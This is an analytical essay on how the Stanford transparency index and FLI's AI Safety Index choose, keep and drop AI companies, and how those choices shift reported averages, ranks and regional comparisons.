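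The researchers stopped searching partly because it was expensive and could miss things. A company's own report also leaves less doubt about whether a vague passage satisfies an indicator, and it gives the company a chance to disclose new information. Companies did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. But the researchers gave no credit for anything a company did not claim, and in 2023 they had sometimes found qualifying information that the company did not think was good enough.

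The team never approached some developers because it had no contacts among their leaders. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that these developers are often outside the United States, such as the makers of Falcon (United Arab Emirates), Qwen and DeepSeek (China), and HyperCLOVA (South Korea). The team also left out Apple, Reka, SambaNova and Snowflake, which released their first prominent models while the work was under way. Because nobody asked DeepSeek, readers can't infer anything about it from its absence, as they might about Cohere from its refusal.

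Voluntary participation tends to favour companies that are already forthcoming, or that expect to do well. xAI submitted no report in 2024 and scored 14 out of 100 when the team rated it anyway a year later. If xAI had scored 14 in 2024, that year's average would have been 55.0 instead of 57.9. This is a rough illustration, because the team replaced or changed most of the indicators between the two editions.

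### Writing reports for companies that refuse

In 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as in 2024. All seven had also taken part that year. The team wrote reports for another six companies so that the index would still cover the main developers.

| Outcome in 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Wrote its own report | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Writer |
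| Submitted no report, so the team wrote one | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Declined and received no score | 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Did not reply and received no score | Stability AI, Zhipu AI |

The last two rows list nine companies. Wan and colleagues count ten that did not participate, but do not name the tenth. They report three of the excuses they heard, without saying which companies gave them. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third argument is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

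A refusal therefore had different consequences for different companies. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Microsoft dropped out of the index, while the team wrote reports for Anthropic and, to represent Europe, for Mistral. Zhipu AI did not reply and was not scored. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply either, but the team scored them because it wanted to include leading Chinese developers. This is a reasonable way to keep the most important companies in the index, but a large company can still avoid a rating if the researchers don't consider it essential.

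To write the six reports, the researchers searched company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and documents filed with regulators. A Chinese-speaking member of the team read the material not in English. They also ran an AI agent on the same sources. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. Some of the agent's results only looked relevant, so the team checked them by hand before combining the two sets of findings. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 4, which was also the flagship model on which Anthropic was scored.

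All 13 companies could then comment on their draft scores, including those that had submitted nothing. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. A company that does not comment on its draft misses the chance of a similar gain.

The three highest scorers in 2025 wrote their own reports, and the team wrote the reports for the three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI). Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. But more open companies are also more likely to volunteer, so the gap does not show how much a company gains by writing its own report. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI without writing one, and earned nearly every point OpenAI did. Anthropic and Mistral both stopped writing their own reports between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic lost five points and Mistral lost 37, while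 Google, which wrote its own report both times, lost six.

### Who answered FLI's survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades every company it selects, whether or not the company responds to its survey, using public evidence and any survey answers. FLI (2025) lists responses from three of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition, and Fortune (2025) reports responses from five of eight in December. xAI must have been one of the five, because FLI describes the company's failure to respond in 2026 as its first.

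| Edition | Answered | Did not answer | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| December 2025 | xAI and four others | Three companies | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | 5 of 9 (56%) |

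In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded to FLI's 85-question survey only by pointing to documents they had already published. OpenAI decided not to support the project. FLI had cut the survey to 33 questions by July 2025, which may have made companies more willing to answer.

Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the higher participation "shows that they care". Participation has risen since 2024, but the response rate fell slightly in the latest edition because FLI added Mistral, which did not answer. xAI also stopped answering, so at least one company that had ignored the December survey must have answered in July.

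### How silence affects an FLI grade

A company that does not answer can lose points because reviewers have less evidence, particularly on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public. The July 2026 survey asked 16 questions about whistleblowing policies and others about outside testing and internal use of models. FLI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI received a C- for Governance and Accountability in July 2025, when it answered the survey, and an F a year later, when it did not. The missing answers may have contributed to the lower grade, but xAI's conduct and the panel had also changed.

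Answering the survey also affects a company's score directly, because it is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, the difference between an F and an A on this indicator would be worth about 0.07 points overall. That is small, but in July 2026 Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

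In 2024 the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's Transparency and Communication grade by one step if the company did not engage with its survey, and told reviewers not to penalize the silence again. xAI and Zhipu AI received the highest grade in that domain, a C. Removing the penalty would have raised the other companies' overall scores by only about 0.06 points, too little to change the ranking.

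Later results are mixed. In July 2026 the five companies that answered the survey took the first five places, with an average score of 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. In July 2025, however, Anthropic came first and Google DeepMind third without answering, while Zhipu AI answered and came sixth out of seven. The companies that did not answer that year averaged 1.46, compared with 1.32 for those that did. Not answering probably lowers a company's score somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the gap in 2026. Companies that do more about safety may also have more to report in a survey.

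FLI cannot independently verify the answers companies give it. In 2024, for example, Zhipu AI reported that it used watermarks to identify AI-generated content, but did not appear to document this on its website. FLI publishes the responses and marks them clearly in its grading sheets, so readers can at least see which evidence comes from the company. It could also publish a second score based only on public evidence, to show how much a company's grade depends on having answered.

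### Developers missing from FLI's list

FLI rarely explains why it left a company out, although Safe Superintelligence is an exception. The reasons in the table are therefore inferred from FLI's rules, which favour companies that have, or once had, models at the frontier. None of these developers can qualify under the regional rule, because FLI already includes companies from North America, Europe and Asia.

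| Developer | Likely reason for FLI's omission | Other coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capability | FMTI, SaferAI, Seoul Tracker |
| Microsoft | Capability | SaferAI, Seoul Tracker; FMTI in 2024 only |
| NVIDIA | Capability | SaferAI, Seoul Tracker |
| Cohere | Capability | SaferAI, Seoul Tracker; FMTI in 2023 only |
| MiniMax | Capability | Seoul Tracker |
| Moonshot AI, Xiaomi | Capability, though both compete near the cut-off | None of these three |
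| ByteDance, Tencent | Capability | None of these three |
| Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI | Not companies; probably also capability | None of these three |

The FLI Index's omission of Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere is the easiest to make up for, because SaferAI has scored the frameworks of all four. Those scores do not cover everything, however, such as how Microsoft treats whistleblowers. Microsoft tied for second place in the Cambridge review of company policies in 2023, but readers cannot tell from the FLI Index whether it has kept up.

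The Chinese companies have much less coverage, and only MiniMax appears on any of the other three lists. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, could be strong candidates if an index chose companies by number of users. FLI's three Chinese companies therefore do not fully represent the country's industry.

The nonprofits are already open about how they build their models, so an index would probably reveal less new information about them. But this openness does not mean they test for dangerous capabilities.

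There is no known case of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaving out a company that had a model in Arena's top ten. FLI rated all seven companies that qualified in December 2025. The July 2026 edition is less clear, because FLI mentions only that DeepSeek was outside the top ten. Moonshot AI and Xiaomi are the obvious companies to check for in the archived ranking.

### What another company costs

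Adding the nine companies in the table would double FLI's list. Its researchers would have to gather evidence for 666 combinations of company and indicator instead of 333, and search in Chinese for five of the new companies. Each reviewer would read twice as many grading sheets and would be more likely to apply standards unevenly. FLI would also have to send out nine more surveys and follow up to get answers.

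For the FMTI, two researchers independently score each company on 100 indicators, so one more company means 200 more judgements. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company, and had to discuss each one. They also emailed and met with companies that contested their scores. A publisher that skipped these exchanges to save time would probably give the companies it added lower scores than they deserved.

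Some companies would be easier to add than others. FLI already uses SaferAI's evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, and SaferAI has evidence on Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The FMTI team has also collected material on Amazon. ByteDance and Tencent would need much more original research, although FLI has already prepared an account of Chinese regulation for its reviewers. AI agents could reduce the work of searching, but the FMTI team found that its agent did best with scattered information about how people use models. It was weaker on how companies build them, which usually requires reading a few long documents closely.

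A publisher has to weigh these drawbacks against what unrated companies avoid. They get no grade for journalists to report, no list of recommendations and no survey about their whistleblowing policy. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini that suggests this matters. An earlier audit had found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three companies had greatly reduced the gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the other three had a year earlier.

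The FMTI's own results are weaker evidence for such an effect. The eight developers that the team scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved by an average of 19 points, but the six newcomers in 2024 scored only about one point lower than those eight. The newcomers had all volunteered and could also disclose new information in their reports, so they are a poor guide to how unrated companies behave.

Adding all nine companies at once would probably give FLI's reviewers too much work. Moonshot AI and Xiaomi have the best claim under FLI's rule because they are closest to the cut-off, while Amazon and Microsoft would be easier to add and have more influence over business customers. For the rest, FLI could at least name the companies it considered, as the FMTI team does, so that readers know which ones it rejected and which it never considered.

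## Changing the list between editions

A publisher has to choose its companies again for every edition, and some that qualified last time will no longer do so. Applying a strict cut-off drops them just when readers want to know whether they have improved. If the publisher instead keeps every company it has ever rated, the criterion applies only to new companies, and the list slowly fills with ones that would not qualify today.

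Wan and colleagues argue that an index needs repeated editions to be valuable, because these reveal trends. Only six of the ten companies in the first FMTI also appeared in both later editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Readers cannot compare scores across all three editions for the other four companies, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection and Stability AI.

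A fair comparison between editions requires stable indicators as well as a stable list of companies. The FMTI team kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged for 2025, while FLI took 35 of its 37 indicators for July 2026 from the previous edition. FLI's grades are therefore easier to compare over time, so it loses a more useful comparison when it drops a company.

A strict cut-off also gives companies a way to avoid being rated. A company that kept its best model off Arena could fall out of the top ten even as its models became more capable. A publisher can prevent this with a retention rule, which keeps a company on the list after it stops meeting the main criterion.

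### The extensions for Meta and DeepSeek

FLI's main criterion lets a company stay on the list if it once deployed the most capable models and still invests actively in new ones. Read broadly, this could keep almost every company on the list for as long as it keeps building large models. No company has left the index in four editions.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged that Meta had no model "at the highest capability frontier" but kept the company on its list "for one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July 2026, FLI gave DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten, the same extension in almost the same words.

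FLI sets no minimum for such investment, and it leaves out Safe Superintelligence, which presumably invests in the same kind of research. The reason makes more sense as a forecast that a company spending heavily may soon return to the frontier. Dropping the company for one edition would then leave a gap in its record.

Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, on April 8, three days before FLI consulted the leaderboard. FLI then listed Meta in July without mentioning an exception. Muse Spark may have put Meta back in the top ten, but the lack of a stated exception doesn't prove it, because FLI did not explain Mistral's place either. Meta has kept releasing models since then. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists Muse Spark 1.1 among the new models of July.

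Keeping Meta on the list also let readers see how the company changed between editions. In December FLI advised Meta to complete the survey, and by July it had done so for the first time. Its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. If FLI had dropped Meta in December, readers could have compared the July score only with one from a year earlier.

Keeping a company that has fallen behind makes some grades harder to interpret. In December FLI named the flagship model it evaluated for each of the other seven companies but none for Meta. Meta still received a D for Risk Assessment, a domain that concerns current flagship models, and a D+ for Current Harms, which relies heavily on benchmark results.

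DeepSeek's position after July is uncertain. "One additional iteration" most naturally means the July edition itself, in which case DeepSeek has to qualify again for the next one. It could also mean one more edition after July. FLI's general statement about retention is too garbled to settle the matter. FLI seems to promise a place to "any company that met our other inclusion criteria for the previous index".

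If that is what FLI meant, a company that stops qualifying stays for one more edition. DeepSeek qualified through the leaderboard in December, so it would have used up its extra edition in July. Meta was in the December edition only as an exception, so it would have had to qualify again in July. This reading fits what FLI did with both companies. Under this reading, DeepSeek will lose its place unless V4 or a later model qualifies it for the list. FLI's home page still showed the Summer 2026 edition in autumn, so no later list shows how FLI will decide.

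### How much the dates matter

FLI took about a month longer to get from choosing companies to publishing grades for the July 2026 edition than for the previous one, which left more time for new models to appear.

| Step | December 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| FLI consults the leaderboard | October 8 | April 11 |
| FLI sends the survey | October 13 | April 20 |
| FLI stops collecting evidence | November 8 | June 3 |
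| The panel receives the evidence | November 10 | June 3 |
| FLI publishes the grades | December 2 | July 7 |
| Days from leaderboard to publication | 55 | 87 |

DeepSeek's V4 models reached Arena twelve days too late for FLI's selection. If FLI had waited two weeks and V4 had reached the top ten, DeepSeek would have qualified by its ranking. If FLI had instead consulted the leaderboard on April 7, a day before Muse Spark came out, Meta might have needed a second exception.

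How a company qualified does not affect its grade, but it might affect whether the company is included in the next edition. If FLI allows one extra edition, a company that qualified in July is guaranteed a place in the following edition, but one that FLI kept as an exception is not. A difference of twelve days in April could therefore affect whether DeepSeek receives a grade the following winter.

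FLI kept collecting evidence for 41 days after V4 appeared on Arena. That left time to consider V4 when assessing DeepSeek's safety practices, but FLI had already settled its reason for including DeepSeek on the list. FLI could avoid this problem by using two deadlines. Newcomers need an early deadline because FLI's staff must research them from scratch. For companies already on the list, FLI could check the leaderboard again on the day it stops collecting evidence, with very little extra work.

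Any list will soon be out of date, whatever deadline is set. FLI noted in December that its evidence did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, all of which came out in the 24 days before publication. The four companies behind these models were well established on the list, but similar releases from companies ranked around tenth could have changed which ones qualified.

### The FMTI's rule for inactive developers

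For the 2025 edition of the FMTI, Wan and colleagues excluded developers that had not released a foundation model that year, because they wanted to cover the practices of active developers.

Nine of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition returned in 2025, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined them. The five that left were Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the joint entry of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which had the highest score in 2024. The team had invited Microsoft and Stability AI, so the activity rule does not explain their absence.

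Wan and colleagues do not say whether the rule removed any of the other three. They mention that Aleph Alpha had dramatically changed its business model, which may be why it left. They contacted ten companies without success and name nine of them. None of the three is among those nine, so the team contacted at most one of the three.

Anyone can check whether a company released a model in a given year, and the answer doesn't depend on voters' tastes. A rule based on releases would have kept Meta on FLI's list in December 2025 without an exception, because Meta had released Llama 4 that year. But a company could keep its place by releasing a minor model, and the rule would drop a company that stops releasing models even if millions of people still use its old ones.

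The rule suits a transparency index better than a safety index. A developer that held back its models for a year as a precaution would drop off the list, even though readers interested in safety would probably want to know how it made that decision.

### Buffer zones

Publishers of stock-market indices face the same conflict between stability and accuracy. The FTSE 100 consists of the 100 largest qualifying UK companies by market value, and its publisher, FTSE Russell, reviews the list every quarter. If it took the top 100 each time, a company ranked near 100th might leave and return several times in two years.

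The rulebook, FTSE Russell's *FTSE UK Index Series* (2025), prevents this by setting different ranks for entry and exit. A company outside the index joins when it rises to 90th place or higher, and a company inside leaves when it falls to 111th or lower. Companies ranked 91st to 110th normally keep their current status. FTSE Russell also keeps the number of companies constant. If more companies qualify to join than to leave, it removes the lowest-ranked members. If more qualify to leave, it adds the highest-ranked outsiders.

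The FTSE 100 still changes under these buffer rules. FTSE Russell made no changes in June 2025, but it replaced three companies in June 2026 and two more that September. These reviews do not show how many changes a strict cut-off would have caused.

The same idea could work for a list of ten AI developers, ranked by each company's best model. If we scaled down the FTSE's ranks, a company would join at ninth place or higher and leave at 12th or lower, so only companies in 10th and 11th place would keep their current status. That range is probably too narrow, because Arena's ranks are much less certain than market values. Suppose instead that a company joins at eighth place or higher and leaves at 13th or lower. The table follows two invented companies, J and K, over four editions in which the other nine members stay in the top ten.

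| Edition | J's rank | K's rank | Tenth member under a strict top ten | Tenth member with the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | J | J |
| 2 | 12 | 9 | K | J |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | J | J |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | K | K |

With a strict cut-off, J and K swap places three times, so neither has grades from two editions in a row. With the buffer, they swap once, in the fourth edition, when K has clearly overtaken J. Readers can therefore follow J for three editions and see whether it acted on its earlier grades.

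The disadvantage is that K, which ranked ninth in the second edition, received no grade until the fourth, a delay of twelve months at two editions a year. This delay matters more for a safety index than for a share index, because a fast-rising developer may be the one whose precautions nobody has examined. FTSE Russell has a fast-entry rule for large companies that list their shares between reviews, but FLI could not easily copy it, since a company that joined late would have little time to answer the survey.

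FLI has a simpler option because it does not need a fixed number of companies. It could add companies when they reach tenth place and remove them only when they fall to 13th or lower. K would then join in the second edition and J would stay until the fourth. The list would have eleven companies for two editions, which would mean more work for FLI's staff but no gaps in the record.

A buffer can also depend on time. For the FTSE All-Share, a broader index, FTSE Russell requires a newcomer's investable shares to be worth at least £50 million. It removes an existing member on this ground only if the value stays below £30 million for two consecutive quarters. This rule resembles FLI's "one additional iteration", but FTSE Russell applies its rule to every company and does not have to judge any company's investment in research.

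FLI did not publish ranks for Meta or DeepSeek, so its reports don't show whether a buffer based on rank would have kept Meta on the list in December or DeepSeek in July. For example, Meta would have stayed automatically if it ranked twelfth, but if it ranked 25th, FLI would have had to drop it or justify an exception.

### What a published rule should state

The publisher should state its data source, the date, the threshold, any exceptions and the conditions for removal, so that a reader with the same data can apply the rule and get the same list. FLI's July 2026 account gives a date but no condition for removal beyond the length of DeepSeek's extension. A complete rule for an index like FLI's could be short.

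| Part of the rule | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Data source | Arena's overall text ranking with style control, with companies ranked by their best model. We will archive the ranking and publish the top 15 companies. |
| Date | The last ranking published by April 1 or October 1. We will check existing members again when we stop collecting evidence. |
| Threshold | We rate every company in tenth place or higher. |
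| Exceptions | If no company from the EU qualifies, we add the highest-ranked one and mark it in the results. |
| Removal | We remove a company if it ranks 13th or lower in two editions in a row. |

Under this rule, FLI would not have needed a special reason to keep Meta in December or DeepSeek in July, because each had qualified for the previous edition. Both companies would also have known what they had to do to stay on the list.

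An index's rules cannot cover every event, such as a merger between two companies or the closure of Arena. When its own rules do not settle a question, FTSE Russell decides according to a published statement of principles, announces the decision as early as it can and considers whether to clarify the rules. Companies can appeal, including those that want to join. An AI index could offer appeals over factual mistakes, such as a wrong rank, but it should not let a company appeal merely because it does not want a grade.

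The publisher should also keep a record of changes. FTSE Russell's *FTSE 100 Historic Additions and Deletions* (2025) lists every company that has joined or left since January 1984, with notes on events such as takeovers. Its *FTSE UK Index Series History of Ground Rule Updates* records changes to the rules. A record for the FLI Index would need only five entries so far: the additions of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and the extensions for Meta and DeepSeek.

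## What the choice of companies does to the grades

If reviewers follow the Future of Life Institute's absolute standards, Anthropic would have received its 2.66 in July 2026 whether or not Mistral was on the list. But ranks, averages and counts of failing companies depend on the list, and news reports tend to quote these results.

Some comments in the July 2026 edition compare companies with one another. For example, FLI calls Z.ai more transparent than "its Chinese peers" and praises OpenAI's "comparatively broad" risk assessment. These comments do not show that the grades themselves were relative. If the grades were relative, adding a very weak company would probably raise the others' grades, yet DeepSeek, whose grades are closest to Mistral's, lost more than half its score in the edition that added Mistral. This is weak evidence against relative grading, because DeepSeek's conduct may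 also have changed. FLI could test for the effect by withholding evidence about the newcomer from a few reviewers and comparing their grades with the other reviewers' grades.

### How each newcomer lowered FLI's average

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
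| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 |
| **Average of all rated companies** | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| **Average of the seven in all three editions** | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

Between the last two editions the average fell by 0.28 points, which is nearly a full grade step. Part of this fall is a composition effect, meaning a change in an average that comes from a change in who is counted and not from a change in anyone's score. The effect of one newcomer is:

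(newcomer's score − average of the other companies) / number of companies, including the newcomer

Adding Mistral changed the average by (0.33 − 1.39) / 9, or about −0.12 points. The average for the eight companies that FLI had already rated in December fell from 1.56 to 1.39. About two fifths of the apparent decline therefore comes from adding Mistral, and the rest comes from lower scores among those eight.

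In the previous edition, adding Alibaba Cloud, which scored 0.98, made the rise in the average grade smaller. The average went from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.56 in December, but the seven continuing companies averaged 1.64 in December.

Over the whole year, the addition of two companies turned a rise in the average score into a fall. The average for the seven companies in all three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47, but the average for all rated companies fell from 1.40 to 1.27. A reader who saw only the overall average would conclude that those seven had become less careful.

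The median, or middle score, also depends on which companies are rated. It fell from 1.15 in December to 0.88 in July 2026, but only to 1.10 for the eight companies rated both times. Few companies score close to the middle, so adding one company at the bottom is enough to shift the median from one cluster of scores towards another.

### Whether the remaining fall is real

The two indicators FLI added for July 2026, on safety incidents and military use, probably did not cause the continuing companies' fall of 0.16 points. Both are in the Current Harms domain, where the eight companies' average rose from 1.36 in December to 1.44 in July, based on converting the published letter grades back into numbers. The steepest fall was in Risk Assessment, from 1.70 to 1.11, where FLI kept the same six indicators.

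The panel also changed, as two of December's eight reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. A harsher panel would probably have lowered everyone's scores, but the three leaders lost only 0.11 points between them. xAI, which had stopped answering the survey, lost 0.52, and DeepSeek lost 0.55. Without those two, the continuing companies' average would have fallen by only 0.04, so they account for most of the decline.

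The improvement during 2025 is harder to interpret because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed its method between the July and December editions. It dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks, added indicators for voluntary commitments, and enlarged the panel from six reviewers to eight. Z.ai and DeepSeek accounted for about two thirds of the seven companies' combined gain in the December edition, which was also the first in which FLI gave reviewers an account of Chinese regulation.

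### What last place means

In each of the last three editions, the newcomer came last: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December and Mistral in July 2026. FLI already rates the leading developers, so it is now adding companies behind them, which tend to have published less about safety. If the pattern continues, the average grade will keep falling as the index grows, even if no company changes its behaviour.

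Last place also means a different level of performance each time. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 was the lowest score in December, but the same score would have put it fifth in July 2026. The company moved up from eighth to sixth in July even though its score fell to 0.87, because xAI and DeepSeek dropped below it and Mistral entered at the bottom.

Boursorama's headline on the AFP report accurately named Mistral as last in the ranking, but that rank means only that the eight other companies FLI chose scored higher. Mistral could not have come last in December because FLI did not rate it then, and nobody knows how Moonshot AI or Xiaomi would have scored. Mistral also scored only 0.14 points below DeepSeek, less than half a grade step, and both received an F. Mistral's low grades in all six domains are better evidence about the company than its rank.

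### The transparency index's fall from 58 to 41

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and coverage of the index focused on the drop. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) titled its article *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. AIgazine ran the headline *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, and Exame, in Brazil, reported in its headline that companies' transparency had plummeted from 58 points to 40. None of the three headlines mentions that the researchers had rated a different set of companies than in 2024.

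| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 44 to 71 | 95 |
| Writer | 44 to 71 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | 32 |
| Alibaba | Not rated | 26 |
| Midjourney | Not rated | 14 |
| xAI | Not rated | 14 |
| **Average of all rated developers** | 57.9 (14 developers) | 40.7 (13 developers) |
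| **Average of the nine rated in both years** | 52 to 58 | 49.2 |

Some of these figures are reconstructions. For most of the continuing companies, the 2024 score is the 2025 score minus the change that Wan and colleagues report. Mistral's 18 is the total implied by the official average minus the other twelve scores. The ranges for IBM and Writer are based on Bommasani and colleagues, who describe both as near the 2024 average rather than more than one standard deviation (about 14 points) from it. Several of the 2025 scores come from AIgazine, whose figures agree with the group averages that Wan and colleagues give.

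The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points. Without them the 2025 average would have been 49.2, so adding them accounts for 8.5 points of the 17-point fall, or about half. The other half combines the effects of five developers leaving and the remaining nine scoring between three and nine points less than in 2024. The five that left included the highest scorer of 2024, with 85 points, and the lowest, with 33.

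Even that smaller fall may not mean the nine disclosed less. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and altered another 36, often to make them stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have, so a company that published the same information both years could lose the point.

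There is other evidence that some companies did retreat. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5. It also describes how the order changed among the six companies scored every year, a comparison that newcomers cannot affect. Seven of the nine companies lost points, nearly 15 on average, but IBM gained at least 24 and Writer also rose.

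The choice of companies had much less effect on the previous year's rise. Bommasani and colleagues reported that the overall average rose by 21 points and that the eight developers rated in both years gained 19 on average. Publishing both figures together lets readers see how much of a change comes from changing which companies are rated.

### Claims about the whole industry

Publishers often draw conclusions about the industry from the companies they rate, and some of these conclusions depend more than others on which companies are included. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that no company had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These are controlled experiments that measure whether AI helps people cause serious harm. Removing a company from the list would not change this finding, and adding one would change it only if that company had run such a trial.

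The finding that Existential Safety is the weakest domain "industry-wide" is also well supported for the nine rated companies. Six of them received an F, and none scored above a D+. An unrated developer could still be an exception. Safe Superintelligence, which FLI leaves out because it has not released a model, might have a more serious plan than any of the nine, or it might have no plan.

Percentages are more sensitive to the choice of companies. Five of the nine companies FLI rated, or 56 percent, had published a safety framework. If FLI also rated Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have all published one, the share would be 69 percent. Neither figure is the share for the whole industry, because nobody has listed all the developers that ought to have a framework.

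A large gap between groups of companies can hold up well when the selection of companies changes. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported "a clear divide" between three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other companies it rated. The leaders averaged 1.28 points more. The gap grew to 1.56 in July 2026, and it would still have grown, to 1.48, without the newcomer Mistral.

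### Averages by country

The July 2026 scores seem to show a clear order, with American companies first, Chinese companies second and Europe last. The table gives the averages with Google DeepMind counted once as American and once as European.

| Group | Companies | Average | Range | Failing grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, with Google DeepMind | 5 | 1.78 | 0.65 to 2.66 | 1 of 5 |
| Chinese | 3 | 0.74 | 0.47 to 0.88 | 1 of 3 |
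| European, without Google DeepMind | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 of 1 |
| American, without Google DeepMind | 4 | 1.73 | 0.65 to 2.66 | 1 of 4 |
| European, with Google DeepMind | 2 | 1.17 | 0.33 to 2.01 | 1 of 2 |

Moving one company more than triples Europe's average and lifts it above China's. The American average hardly changes, but American companies' scores vary widely. Anthropic scored about four times as high as xAI, which also scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Someone choosing a model on safety grounds would learn more from the companies' individual scores than from their nationalities.

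The gap between American and Chinese companies has also varied. With Google DeepMind counted as American, it was 1.26 points in July 2025, 0.83 in December and 1.04 in July 2026. The gap has run in the same direction each time, so it is not just an accident of one edition. But two or three companies cannot represent a country's whole industry. The table also compares several of America's strongest developers with a European company that FLI very likely added for its location.

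### One failing grade from each region

FLI bases its conclusion that inadequate safety is a global problem on one failing grade each from the United States, China and Europe, a count that Axios repeated. The index rated five American companies, three Chinese companies and one European company, so the failure rates are 20, 33 and 100 percent. The count makes the three regions look similar, while the percentages might lead a reader to conclude that Europe has by far the worst problem. The groups are too small to support either that conclusion or FLI's.

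Two of the three failing companies were also on the list for special reasons, DeepSeek as an exception and Mistral probably under the regional rule. Without them, xAI would have been the only failing company, and the finding would have been about the United States. Even xAI was close to passing, with a score of 0.65 when a D- starts at 0.7. Raising its grade by one step in one domain would have nearly closed the gap.

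The number of failing companies also changed between editions, from two in July 2025 to none in December. The two that failed in July were the only Chinese companies on the list at the time.

The same report has better evidence for FLI's conclusion. The highest overall grade was a C+, and even the leading companies did badly on Existential Safety. These results support the view that the problem is not confined to one country, and they don't depend on where three low scorers happen to be based.

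### FLI's caveat about Chinese companies

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute put its caveat about Chinese corporate culture next to the two Chinese companies' failing grades. In the caveat, the institute also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and Britain had no comparable law.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute moved most of this discussion to an appendix. The appendix calls a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies "challenging", partly because it is unclear whether companies are more likely to follow their own promises, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and standards, which are common in China. The key findings at the front of the report mention the failing grades without this warning, so a journalist working quickly from them could easily miss it. Axios's phrase about one company from each region also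 omits the warning.

The grades in individual domains show how much the caveat matters. The averages below come from the published letter grades for July 2026, with Google DeepMind counted as American. They are slightly too low because FLI rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade.

| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
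| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
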